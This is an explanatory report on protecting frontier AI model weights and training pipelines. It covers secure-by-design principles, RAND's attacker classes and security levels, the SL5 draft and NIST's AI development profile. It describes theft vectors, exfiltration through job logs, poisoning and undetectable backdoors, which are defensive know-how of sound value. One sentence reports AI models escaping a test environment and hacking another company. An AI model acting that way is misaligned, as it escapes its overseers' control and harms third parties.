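# Secure-by-Design Engineering for AI Model Weights and Training Pipelines

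## What is protected, and what "secure by design" means

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the best of its time. Developers train it by running a learning algorithm over enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. This produces a file of numbers, called weights, that hold everything the model has learned to do. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and anyone who interferes with training may be able to change how the model behaves. Secure-by-design engineering is an approach to both dangers, taken from ordinary software, in which the maker builds protection into a system's design and default settings from the start and takes responsibility for whether it works.

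### From raw data to a working service

The training pipeline is the data, code, machines and steps that produce a model. It begins with data collection, in which the developer scrapes public web pages, buys collections of text and images, and filters the result with its own code. Much of this material is public, so keeping it secret achieves little. The American research organisation RAND (2024) gave this as one reason its study of AI security focused on weights and left training data aside. The developer needs assurance that nobody has slipped something into the data. It also needs to keep its filtering code and its recipe for mixing sources secret.

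Pre-training uses most of the computing. The weights start as random numbers. The model predicts the next piece of text, the training code measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly, and the cycle repeats for weeks or months. Chips fail during a run that long, so the code regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. Each late checkpoint is a nearly finished model, including old ones that people forgot to delete. The other assets at this stage are the training code and the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into.

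Fine-tuning turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. The developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, then usually scores its answers and adjusts the weights so that later answers score higher. The scores often come from a reward model, a separate model that has learned which answers people prefer. Anyone who alters the reward model changes what the main model learns without touching the main model itself. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a profile from the US standards institute NIST, accordingly lists reward models with weights and pipelines among the things that need secure storage.

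Next, staff evaluate the model, sometimes using versions that the developer has not trained to refuse anything. Those versions and the hidden test questions both need protection. Finally, the developer loads the finished weights onto many servers, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. Cryptographic keys matter at every stage but most of all here, because they decrypt the stored weights and let one machine prove its identity to another. A thief who has the encrypted file needs only the key, which is a few dozen bytes long, to obtain the model.

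Suppose the reference model has 1 trillion parameters (the individual weights), each stored in one byte. Its weights would take up 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A full training checkpoint is larger because a common training method also keeps two running averages for every parameter. If each parameter and each average takes four bytes, the checkpoint is 12 terabytes. A thief who only wants to run the model does not need the averages.

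The size of the weights helps the defender a little. RAND's researchers assumed that frontier models take up terabytes, and reasoned that this makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. The architecture lacks this protection because an engineer can memorise it.

### Why a theft is final

A developer cannot recall a stolen weights file, because the thief can easily copy it and the developer cannot reach the copies. Models have already leaked. RAND cited press reports of leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, and judged that at least one of the two had been among the leading models of its day.

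A stolen copy also runs without most of the developer's safeguards. Request filters, misuse monitoring by staff and account closures work only on the developer's own service, which the thief does not use. Refusals trained into the weights remain in the stolen copy, but further fine-tuning can remove them. According to RAND, an attacker who holds the weights needs only the model's architecture and the chips to run it, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

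The economics also favour the thief, who gets the benefit of the data, computing and research behind the weights without paying for them. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, $78 million buys more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The prices date from 2024, but the gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact figures.

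### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify harms by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that only authorised people can change it, and availability means that authorised people can use it when they need it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) already described the corresponding violations as unauthorised release, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use.

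A contractor who copies a checkpoint from a training run to a private account breaks confidentiality. An intruder who edits the reward model to favour a certain kind of answer breaks integrity. An intruder who erases the checkpoints breaks availability, and the developer has to pay for weeks of computing again.

Saltzer and Schroeder noted that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, and that an intruder can modify information without being able to see it. Both points apply directly to AI developers. The second means that keeping the weights secret does not by itself protect training from tampering.

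The goals also conflict with one another. Spare copies of a checkpoint protect the training run against loss, but each is another copy that could be stolen. RAND's study, which also provides a widely used five-level scale for protecting weights, covers only confidentiality and explicitly excludes integrity and availability. A developer could follow all of its recommendations and still train on tampered data.

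### The principles of 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder called security a negative requirement because the designer must anticipate every threat to show that no unauthorised use is possible. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple, because people have to inspect it closely for errors that normal use never brings to light.
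- Fail-safe defaults: start from no access, and state the conditions under which someone gets it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: rely on secret keys and let reviewers see the mechanism.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, which different people can hold.
- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the access the task needs.
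- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share, since information can leak through it from one to another.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

Least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access their work requires, contributes the most to protecting a model. A program that filters web pages needs to read raw data and write clean data, but doesn't need to open a checkpoint. An evaluator needs the model's answers, so the developer can give her an interface that takes questions and returns text without letting her read the weights. An attacker who takes over her account then gets only that interface. RAND's researchers observed that most uses of weights require only this kind of limited access. Least privilege is harder to apply to engineers who diagnose failing runs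 or make the model faster, because some of them need to read the weights themselves.

Fail-safe defaults deny access unless it has been explicitly granted, which makes mistakes easier to notice. If a developer lists the people who may read the checkpoints and forgets someone, that person will soon complain. If the developer instead lists the people who may not read them, anyone forgotten has access, and the error is likely to go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

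Saltzer and Schroeder also considered an idea from physical security, that reliably recording a theft can sometimes substitute for preventing it. An army that knows the enemy has stolen its plan can draw up another, which makes the stolen one worthless. They thought the idea applied only imperfectly to computers. It applies even less well to weights, because training a new model after detecting a theft does not make the stolen one less useful to the thief.

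### The maker's responsibility

The phrase "secure by design" is now common in policy largely because of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian agency for cyber defence. In April 2023, CISA published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), joint guidance for software makers, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The guidance criticizes makers for shipping flawed products and leaving customers to install the fixes at their own expense.

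CISA and its partners asked makers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, be radically open about flaws, and put senior executives in charge of the effort. They added "secure by default", which means that a product is safe out of the box at no extra charge, just as every new car comes with seatbelts. Customers who depart from the safe settings should know that doing so raises the risk.

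One of their examples shows the difference between designing protection in and adding it later. A website that builds database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types will also run any command hidden in that text. The owner can add a filter for suspicious text, but attackers will look for text it misses. Or the programmer can remove the whole class of attack by using a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

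CISA and its partners held that secure design takes investment at every layer and "cannot be 'bolted on' later". Saltzer and Schroeder had reported similar scepticism about whether anyone can successfully change the basic decisions of a system that began without protection. For example, if a developer's researchers have always been able to open every checkpoint, hundreds of scripts may depend on that access. Removing the access would break the scripts, while a monitor installed to detect theft would have to pick out one bad copy among thousands of ordinary ones. CISA conceded that secure design may raise development costs and that products built this way will still have vulnerabilities. Established AI developers also cannot start from nothing, so much of their work will be retrofitting, even if they call it secure by design.

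CISA had in mind a maker whose product's flaws hurt its customers. A frontier developer builds and runs the system and owns the weights, but much of the harm from their theft may fall on the public. Taking ownership of outcomes therefore means guarding against that harm as well as the company's own commercial loss.

### What became of the programme

In May 2024, CISA launched the voluntary *Secure by Design Pledge*, which has seven goals on matters such as default passwords and security patches. CISA announced 68 software makers as the first signatories. Companies that sign promise a good-faith effort over one year, but the pledge is not legally binding. Cybersecurity Dive reported that industry executives had resisted an earlier version with firmer commitments.

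By April 2025 more than 250 companies had signed the pledge, and the two officials who led the programme, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, were resigning. CISA's acting director said the agency's approach would "evolve". The list grew to 367 organisations by June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), but the number of signatories is poor evidence that products have become safer.

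Under its plan for 2024 to 2026, CISA worked towards products that are "secure by design and default". But the strategy it released in October 2026 puts rapid detection and response ahead of "passive defense", as Coker (2026) reported in *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy*. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* that the agency was still recovering from major workforce cuts.

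Lord and Zabierek have continued their work outside government, founding a nonprofit in November 2026. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) argues that AI has made the case for secure by design more pressing. It says that the flaws AI tools now find have been in shipped code for years, and that operators cannot keep up by patching faster.

### The idea at AI companies

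The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, has applied the approach to its members' own systems. Its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices draws "loosely" on secure by design. The brief includes least privilege under its original name. It includes separation of privilege as "quorum-based access", which requires two or more administrators to cooperate on a critical task. Complete mediation is part of "zero trust", the rule that nobody gets access just by being inside the company network, without a check of identity and device. The brief adds defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not open the system. It also recommends encrypting weights in storage, in backups and in transit.

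"Loosely" is fair, because much of the rest of the Frontier Model Forum's brief covers what a company does once a system exists, such as penetration tests, bounties for reported flaws, patching and breach response plans. Nothing in it corresponds to economy of mechanism. The Forum based the brief on member firms' publications and talks with their security staff, and offered it as a starting point that may not suit every firm. The brief is good evidence of what these companies agree they should do, but weaker evidence of what they have built.

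### Where a model differs from a program

All of these principles grew up around programs that people write and can read. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protective code kept small because a reviewer has to go through it line by line. Nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights. The reference model is a trillion numbers, and no single one means anything by itself. Booth and colleagues warned that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. A developer can easily confirm that a file has not changed since yesterday, but it is much harder to establish that yesterday's file was sound.

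In an AI model, data also acts like code. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from text. A model separates them less clearly, since training data shapes its behaviour and ordinary text from a user can act as an instruction. A developer that reviews all its code but trains on data from unvetted sources has left much of the system's behaviour unreviewed.

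The developer would earn nothing from the reference model if it locked the terabyte of weights in a vault with no network connection. Customers expect answers at any hour, which, as RAND noted, limits how far a commercial developer can isolate the model. Every server that answers them needs the weights in a form its chips can compute with, so encrypting the stored file doesn't protect the weights on those servers.

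## The attackers and the five security levels

A developer cannot close every route to its model weights, because its servers use them all day to answer customers. It therefore has to decide which attackers to defend against. It records that decision in a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do, and which attackers are out of scope.

Computers give off faint radio signals, and a well-equipped listener nearby can sometimes reconstruct data from them. A shielded room blocks the signals but costs a lot to build. A developer that worries about foreign intelligence agencies may need one. Few criminal gangs could carry out the attack, so a developer that worries only about gangs should spend the money elsewhere. A physical security key for logging in is cheap and helps against nearly everyone, so it belongs in almost any plan.

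The choice also depends on whose losses count, since much of the harm may fall on the public. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants hidden behaviour in a model for use in a war, which would not hurt the company's peacetime profits. A company that pays for heavy security when its rivals don't also risks falling behind them. Developers who count only their own losses will therefore tend not to defend against the strongest attackers.

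### RAND's five classes of attacker

Sella Nevo was also the lead author of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study behind the five-level scale. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), listed methods of stealing weights, and worked with the experts to estimate how likely each class was to succeed with each method. They then defined five security levels, one for each class.

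| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | No tools in place, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but already has access |
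| OC4: ordinary state operations | 100 people skilled in hacking, spying and physical operations, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

Attackers' budgets grow tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because it judged that stopping either takes a similar investment, although the defenses needed only partly overlap.

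Budgets can also mislead a defender who is estimating the cost of an attack. Suppose a way of breaking into a popular web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already owns one can reuse it for very little, so the defender shouldn't assume that each attack costs the state $500,000.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies these classes unchanged to the theft of research methods.

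### Thirty-eight ways in

An attack vector is a single technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND listed 38 in nine categories. It included a technique if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, or if several experts said someone had done so in secret. It also included some new techniques, mostly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge.

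- Running unauthorised code (4 vectors), for instance through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
- Compromising credentials (4), such as passwords and login keys.
- Undermining the access control system (4), for instance by breaking its encryption.
- Bypassing the main defences (3), for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights.
- AI-specific attacks (5), such as a prompt that makes the server run the attacker's code.
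- Nontrivial access to data or networks (3), including wiretaps and the radio signals described above.
- Physical access (7), from a planted USB device to a military takeover of the building.
- Supply chain attacks (3), through the products, code and vendors that the developer relies on.
- Human intelligence (5), including bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

Each vector has a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for amateurs and professional opportunists, 4 for crime syndicates and ordinary state operations, and 5 for top-priority state operations. Nine vectors in RAND's table score 1 for every non-state class and higher for at least one state class, though RAND counts eight in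 the study's text. Getting a spy hired and an armed break-in are two of these vectors.

The scores are rough. RAND called them a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with basic security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several defences remain. So a score of 4 does not mean that a particular AI developer has a 60 to 80 percent chance of having its model stolen.

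In other ways, the scores may understate the danger. They describe a single operation, and attackers can try again. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The scores also date from 2024. RAND marked social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and password cracking among the attacks whose nature could change very rapidly, and Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. The estimates for amateurs are probably the most outdated.

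### Stolen credentials, from amateur to state

Credentials are a good vector to follow across the classes because every attacker can try to steal them. RAND gave these scores:

| Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Using credentials left exposed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
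| Expanding access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An amateur with $1,000 can send fake login pages to a developer's whole staff. RAND cited a criminal service that reportedly costs $400 a month and can defeat multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The amateur can also search public code for passwords that programmers left in by mistake.

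A professional opportunist (OC2) has weeks to study one employee. The intruder who breached Uber in 2022 used tailored messages to persuade the victim to let them past an authentication app. The intruder then used that login to reach one of Uber's own security tools and run code on more machines. RAND did not match its historical cases to attacker classes, but this attack required no more than an OC2 budget.

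Crime syndicates can target a company through an employee's personal devices. In the breach of LastPass, a password manager, attackers exploited an old flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer and installed software that recorded keystrokes, including the password they needed. An insider can skip these steps because the company has already issued them credentials.

Three of the four scores have reached 5 by OC4, so a state gains little from stealing credentials more skilfully, but it can also forge them. The attackers behind the SolarWinds breach forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud service. The highest class of attacker may even be able to compromise the system that issues credentials. In 2012, researchers discovered a long-running operation that had exploited a weakness in MD5, a method of fingerprinting files, to forge a certificate with Microsoft's signature. Experts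 also warned RAND about "break glass" accounts, which give lawyers or operations staff emergency access to all the relevant encryption keys. Some of these people have little technical training.

More capable attackers call for different kinds of defence. SL1 requires good passwords and multifactor authentication. SL2 adds physical security keys, which resist fake login pages. At SL3 the developer must assume someone will misuse a valid login, so sensitive actions need approval from several people, and staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, so even a fully authorised account cannot quickly copy out the reference model's terabyte of weights. SL5 requires supervision for everyone with physical access and rules out any alternative way to recover the keys, which removes the emergency accounts.

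### What each level adds

RAND defined each level by the attackers it should stop. It generally introduces a measure against an attack vector at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so a programme to detect disloyal staff first appears at SL3. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

- SL1 should stop amateurs. The developer keeps the weights on internal systems, logs access, updates its software and relies on established security products.
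- SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals. The weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops, a dedicated system manages the encryption keys, and the developer tracks every copy. Outside specialists review the defences.
- SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders. The developer centralises the weights, cuts the number of people who can reach them, watches for unusual activity and builds two independent layers of security.
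- SL4 should stop most ordinary state operations. Hardware takes over the critical protections because the developer no longer trusts software alone, and confidential computing protects the weights while chips use them. There are four independent layers.
- SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Except for production use, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. The developer makes critical hardware and software itself or buys from exceptionally reliable suppliers, and there are eight independent layers.

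SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that announces it has reached SL2 is therefore not claiming that it can stop its own researchers from stealing the model.

The lists of measures are RAND's estimate of the minimum that each level requires. RAND did not intend them as a standard for certifying companies, and a developer could implement everything on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a gang. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed over details of SL3, and much more deeply over SL4 and SL5, which cost the most. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker. Some insisted that a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

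### The SL5 draft standard

RAND's SL5 list was too brief to build from. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to turn it into detailed requirements. The task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* places the project within the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The project's technical group has about 100 people from AI companies, government and data centres. A separate group of industry security leaders advises on the project's direction.

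The first result, version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in March 2026 as a preliminary draft. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) thanked the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but added that being listed does not mean endorsing the whole document.

Most of the draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations in the United States commonly use. An overlay lists what is new or different for a particular use, so an organisation that already follows NIST's controls can see what SL5 would add. The catalogue has no equivalent for some of the draft's requirements for buildings, so Thiergart and colleagues took those from US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

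This version focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing facilities, buying hardware and persuading chip makers to change their designs. A company cannot add shielding or a new chip feature at short notice, though it can tighten its login rules in a week. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A developer could prepare early and put off the more disruptive restrictions until it needed them. The draft leaves out most of the ordinary controls that SL5 also requires, so meeting the draft alone would not be enough to reach SL5.

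Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They cover a much broader range of assets than RAND's study, including research code, the data that goes into models and the models' outputs, and they aim to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. They also treat a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider threat, but leave specific measures against it to a later version.

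The SL5 Task Force's main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company might earn more by running its best model internally than by selling access to it, and a state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage that model. The task force thinks that, on the present course, developers will probably be close to automating their own AI research before they reach SL5.

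### The record of theft

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report evidently did not count the Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND had cited. Intruders had breached other systems at AI companies, including Microsoft's email. In July 2026, OpenAI said its own models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026).

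This record is more reassuring about amateurs than about states. An amateur who stole a famous model would probably boast about it or post it online, so the lack of a public case is fair evidence that amateurs have not succeeded. A state would keep quiet and use its copy in private, and the theft would leave the developer's own copy in place. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also noted that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. The record therefore provides very little evidence about whether SL4 and SL5 attackers have succeeded.

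### Can anyone keep a working file from a state?

Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The breaches RAND cited support this view, since US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft had all invested heavily in security. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Nevo later wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such an attack. The proposed remedy was a set of government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

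But RAND was describing what a developer could buy and build in 2024. Many SL5 measures still needed development, and the researchers left out any that would require novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. RAND also defined SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, so some could still succeed.

Partial protection is worth having because even states have limited resources. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer that reaches SL4 forces a state either to use one of its few OC5 operations on the developer's weights or to choose another target.

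How far a model in daily use can be isolated depends on who uses it. Researchers, and AI models working for them, could use it on a network with no outside connection, as Thiergart and colleagues propose, but paying customers could not. RAND exempted production use from complete isolation at SL5 and recommended developing specialised hardware that would hold the weights and allow only a narrow set of operations on them.

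The objection therefore holds for now for a model that the public can reach over the internet, but the question is still open for one that stays inside the company. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links between sites from a state. Either failure could compromise an otherwise isolated network.

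### Does theft matter if open models are months behind?

Another objection is that protection might work but not be worthwhile, because a state could wait a few months and download an open-weight model close to the frontier instead of stealing a closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

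These figures are hard to reconcile with some of the stronger warnings about theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says stolen weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage, but the evidence suggests a loss of months for models already on sale.

The true lag may be longer, though. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to general ability.

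More importantly, the comparisons start from the day a closed model went on sale. Every model exists inside the company before that, and the leading developers hold models stronger than any they have released. Raschka noted that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, and open models trail the released version by another three months. A thief who copies the weights on the day they are finished then has them six months before open models catch up. If the developer never releases the model, no one can measure the thief's lead from public scores.

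Even a short lead could matter a great deal if the model can speed up AI research, because the thief could use it to build the next one. Thiergart and colleagues have this scenario in mind, and it is a much stronger reason for protection than any that applies to an ageing product. Extra secrecy has little benefit for a model that open-weight rivals have already matched. A developer could reasonably give its strictest protection to new and unreleased models and relax it as they age.

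The lag is also irrelevant to tampering. If an attacker has planted hidden behaviour in a hospital's AI model, the hospital is no safer because someone else has published a model that is nearly as good.

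## Secure development frameworks applied to building a model

RAND's levels help a developer decide which attackers to plan for, but they offer little guidance on how engineers should write code, prepare data and run training jobs. Software makers have had a common guide to secure development since 2020, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. NIST adapted it for AI in July 2024, in the profile by Booth and colleagues.

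### Four groups of practices

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) is a set of practices that a company can add to whatever method it already uses for making software. Each practice contains one or more tasks, with examples of how to carry them out. A company that sells payroll software might apply the four groups like this:

- Prepare the Organization: the company writes down its security requirements, makes named people responsible for them, trains its programmers and separates the machines used for writing code from those that build the product.
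- Protect the Software: it restricts who can change the code, and publishes a digital fingerprint of each release so that customers can check their copy.
- Produce Well-Secured Software: it works out likely attacks before writing the code, has an outsider review the design, tests the result and ships it with safe settings.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities: it collects reports of flaws, fixes them and looks for the cause so that programmers don't repeat the mistake.

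Security generally costs less the earlier a company addresses it. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a draft revision by Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), calls addressing it early "shifting left". The saving could be very large for a model, because a developer that finds tampered documents before pre-training can delete them, while one that finds them afterwards may have to repeat months of computing.

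The SSDF describes outcomes and lets each company choose its methods. NIST says that it is not a checklist, and that companies should consider cost and feasibility when deciding which practices to use. This flexibility lets both a payroll firm and an AI company use it, but two companies can follow the SSDF and have very different security. The framework has no equivalent of RAND's classes of attacker, so following it does not put a developer at any particular security level.

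### What NIST changed for AI

A community profile is NIST's term for the SSDF with additions for one kind of use. The AI profile covers finding data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model, and building it into other software. Of its 48 tasks, 39 keep the wording of SSDF version 1.1, three change it and six are new. Booth and colleagues gave each task a high, medium or low priority. In the profile, a "recommendation" is something a developer should do, and a "consideration" is something it should think about doing.

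The count understates how much is different, because 30 of the 39 tasks with unchanged wording come with added advice. For example, the task of planning a response to flaws now comes with advice to allow for the time and expense of rebuilding a model. The other nine tasks include hardening programmers' computers and choosing secure default settings. An AI company can do these much as any other company would.

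The three modifications are minor. One replaces "reuse" with "use" in a task about bought-in components. Another adds a second example of a scheme for recording where software came from. The third calls for a design review by both automated tools and a qualified person who did not work on the design.

Continuous monitoring of development systems (PO.5.3 in NIST's numbering) is the least novel of the six new tasks, since the SSDF already listed it as an example under another task. The profile makes it a separate, high-priority task. It covers every system that hosts a model, its weights or its training data, and the monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity passes a risk threshold. For example, someone should investigate if an account that normally reads one checkpoint a day suddenly reads 40.

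The next new task is to protect training, testing and fine-tuning data from unauthorised access and changes (PS.1.2). All of this data needs its integrity monitored, and private data also needs its confidentiality monitored. Booth and colleagues also suggest keeping the data for later reference. If a model starts behaving oddly a year after training, staff can then search the data it was trained on.

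A parallel task, PS.1.3, is to protect the weights. The developer should store them apart from the data, restrict access and monitor continuously for theft and tampering. The profile also lists stronger measures, including encryption, digital signatures, approval by several people and networks with no outside connection. The developer should choose among these in proportion to the risk, but the profile has no scale for measuring it.

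The other three new tasks make up a new practice, PW.3, which is to check the integrity of data before use. The developer analyses the data for signs of poisoning and tampering, records where it came from, and includes adversarial samples (inputs made to mislead a model) in training and testing. The first task has high priority and the other two have medium priority.

Oddly, the strictest advice about weights appears under an unchanged task about storing code (PS.1.1). There Booth and colleagues recommend storing reward models separately from the main model and its data. They give no reason, but separation prevents an intruder who gets into the main store from also changing how the training process scores the model's answers. They also recommend permitting "indirect access only" to weights and suggest that developers consider preventing all human access. They define neither phrase, but indirect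 access presumably means working through a service that returns only results.

### Fine-tuning last week's checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune last week's checkpoint of the reference model on 50,000 medical answers to see whether its diagnoses improve. At a company with lax development practices, she copies the terabyte of weights to her team's server, downloads the answers from a public site, runs a script and saves a new checkpoint every hour. By evening the server holds about ten copies of a nearly finished model, and nobody has recorded where the answers came from.

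A developer that followed the profile closely might handle the same request this way:

1. She submits a job that names the checkpoint, the data and the code. The system checks that her role covers this model, and sends unusual requests to a second person for approval.
2. Software confirms that the dataset matches the publisher's copy and looks for signs of poisoning. If nobody can establish who wrote the answers, the record states that their origin is unknown.
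3. A colleague and an automated tool check her script. They do the same if an AI model wrote it, because the profile makes no distinction between human and AI code.
4. The job runs in an approved environment, under an account that can read this one checkpoint. She sees error curves and sample answers, but cannot open the file.
5. If the job uses a reward model, it reads it from a separate store and has no permission to change it.
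6. Monitoring software raises an alert if the job tries to read other checkpoints or send data somewhere unexpected.
7. The new weights go into the protected store, with a record of the checkpoint, data and code that produced them. Staff then test the model again, since fine-tuning may have changed behaviour that earlier tests covered.

The fourth step is the weak point. The researcher has only indirect access to the weights, but her code must read and adjust them directly. A malicious script could hide pieces of the weights in its log files. If each job can write 100 megabytes of logs, copying the whole terabyte would take 10,000 jobs. With no limit on the logs, one job might be enough. Indirect access therefore protects the weights only if the developer also reviews the code and restricts what a job can send out.

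Failed jobs cause a different problem, since whoever diagnoses them may need to look inside the model. The developer can build tools that return averages or a few selected values, but it has to anticipate what researchers will need, and somebody has to step in when the tools break. Preventing all human access is probably realistic only for a developer that already has good tools for routine work, so Booth and colleagues were sensible to make it a consideration.

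Approvals also take time. A team that runs 200 small experiments a week won't wait for a manager to read each request, and will look for ways around the rule if it has to. A workable system would approve common datasets and scripts in advance, so people review only the exceptions.

### Where the profile runs out

Booth and colleagues warn that AI blurs the usual boundary between code and data, and their own table covers weights under both headings. This matters most where the profile extends code review to models. One recommendation is to scan all models for malware and backdoors. A scanner can find malicious code packed into a model file, but a backdoor in the weights is a learned behaviour with no line of code to find, so the recommendation may be impossible to carry out in full. Experiments on poisoned training data support this concern.

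A model's origin is also harder to track than a program's. A developer can keep every version of the code that defines and trains a model, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning. Booth and colleagues acknowledge limits in tracking everything that went into those weights. They advise developers to use secure practices fully where they can, go as far as possible elsewhere, and document what remains uncovered. A list of these gaps would be useful to an outside reviewer. Signatures and provenance records can close some of these gaps.

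The profile's biggest omission is deployment, which is left out to match the scope of the SSDF and the executive order that required the profile. Developers therefore get no guidance from it on protecting the servers that run the model for customers after release.

The profile also has no examples of how to carry out its AI-specific advice. NIST was considering adding some in a later version. Without them, a small developer has to work out for itself what "indirect access" should look like.

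### What has happened since

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had led to the profile. The profile stayed in place, and NIST still listed it in April 2026. The revocation changed little in practice for private developers because the profile had always been voluntary for them.

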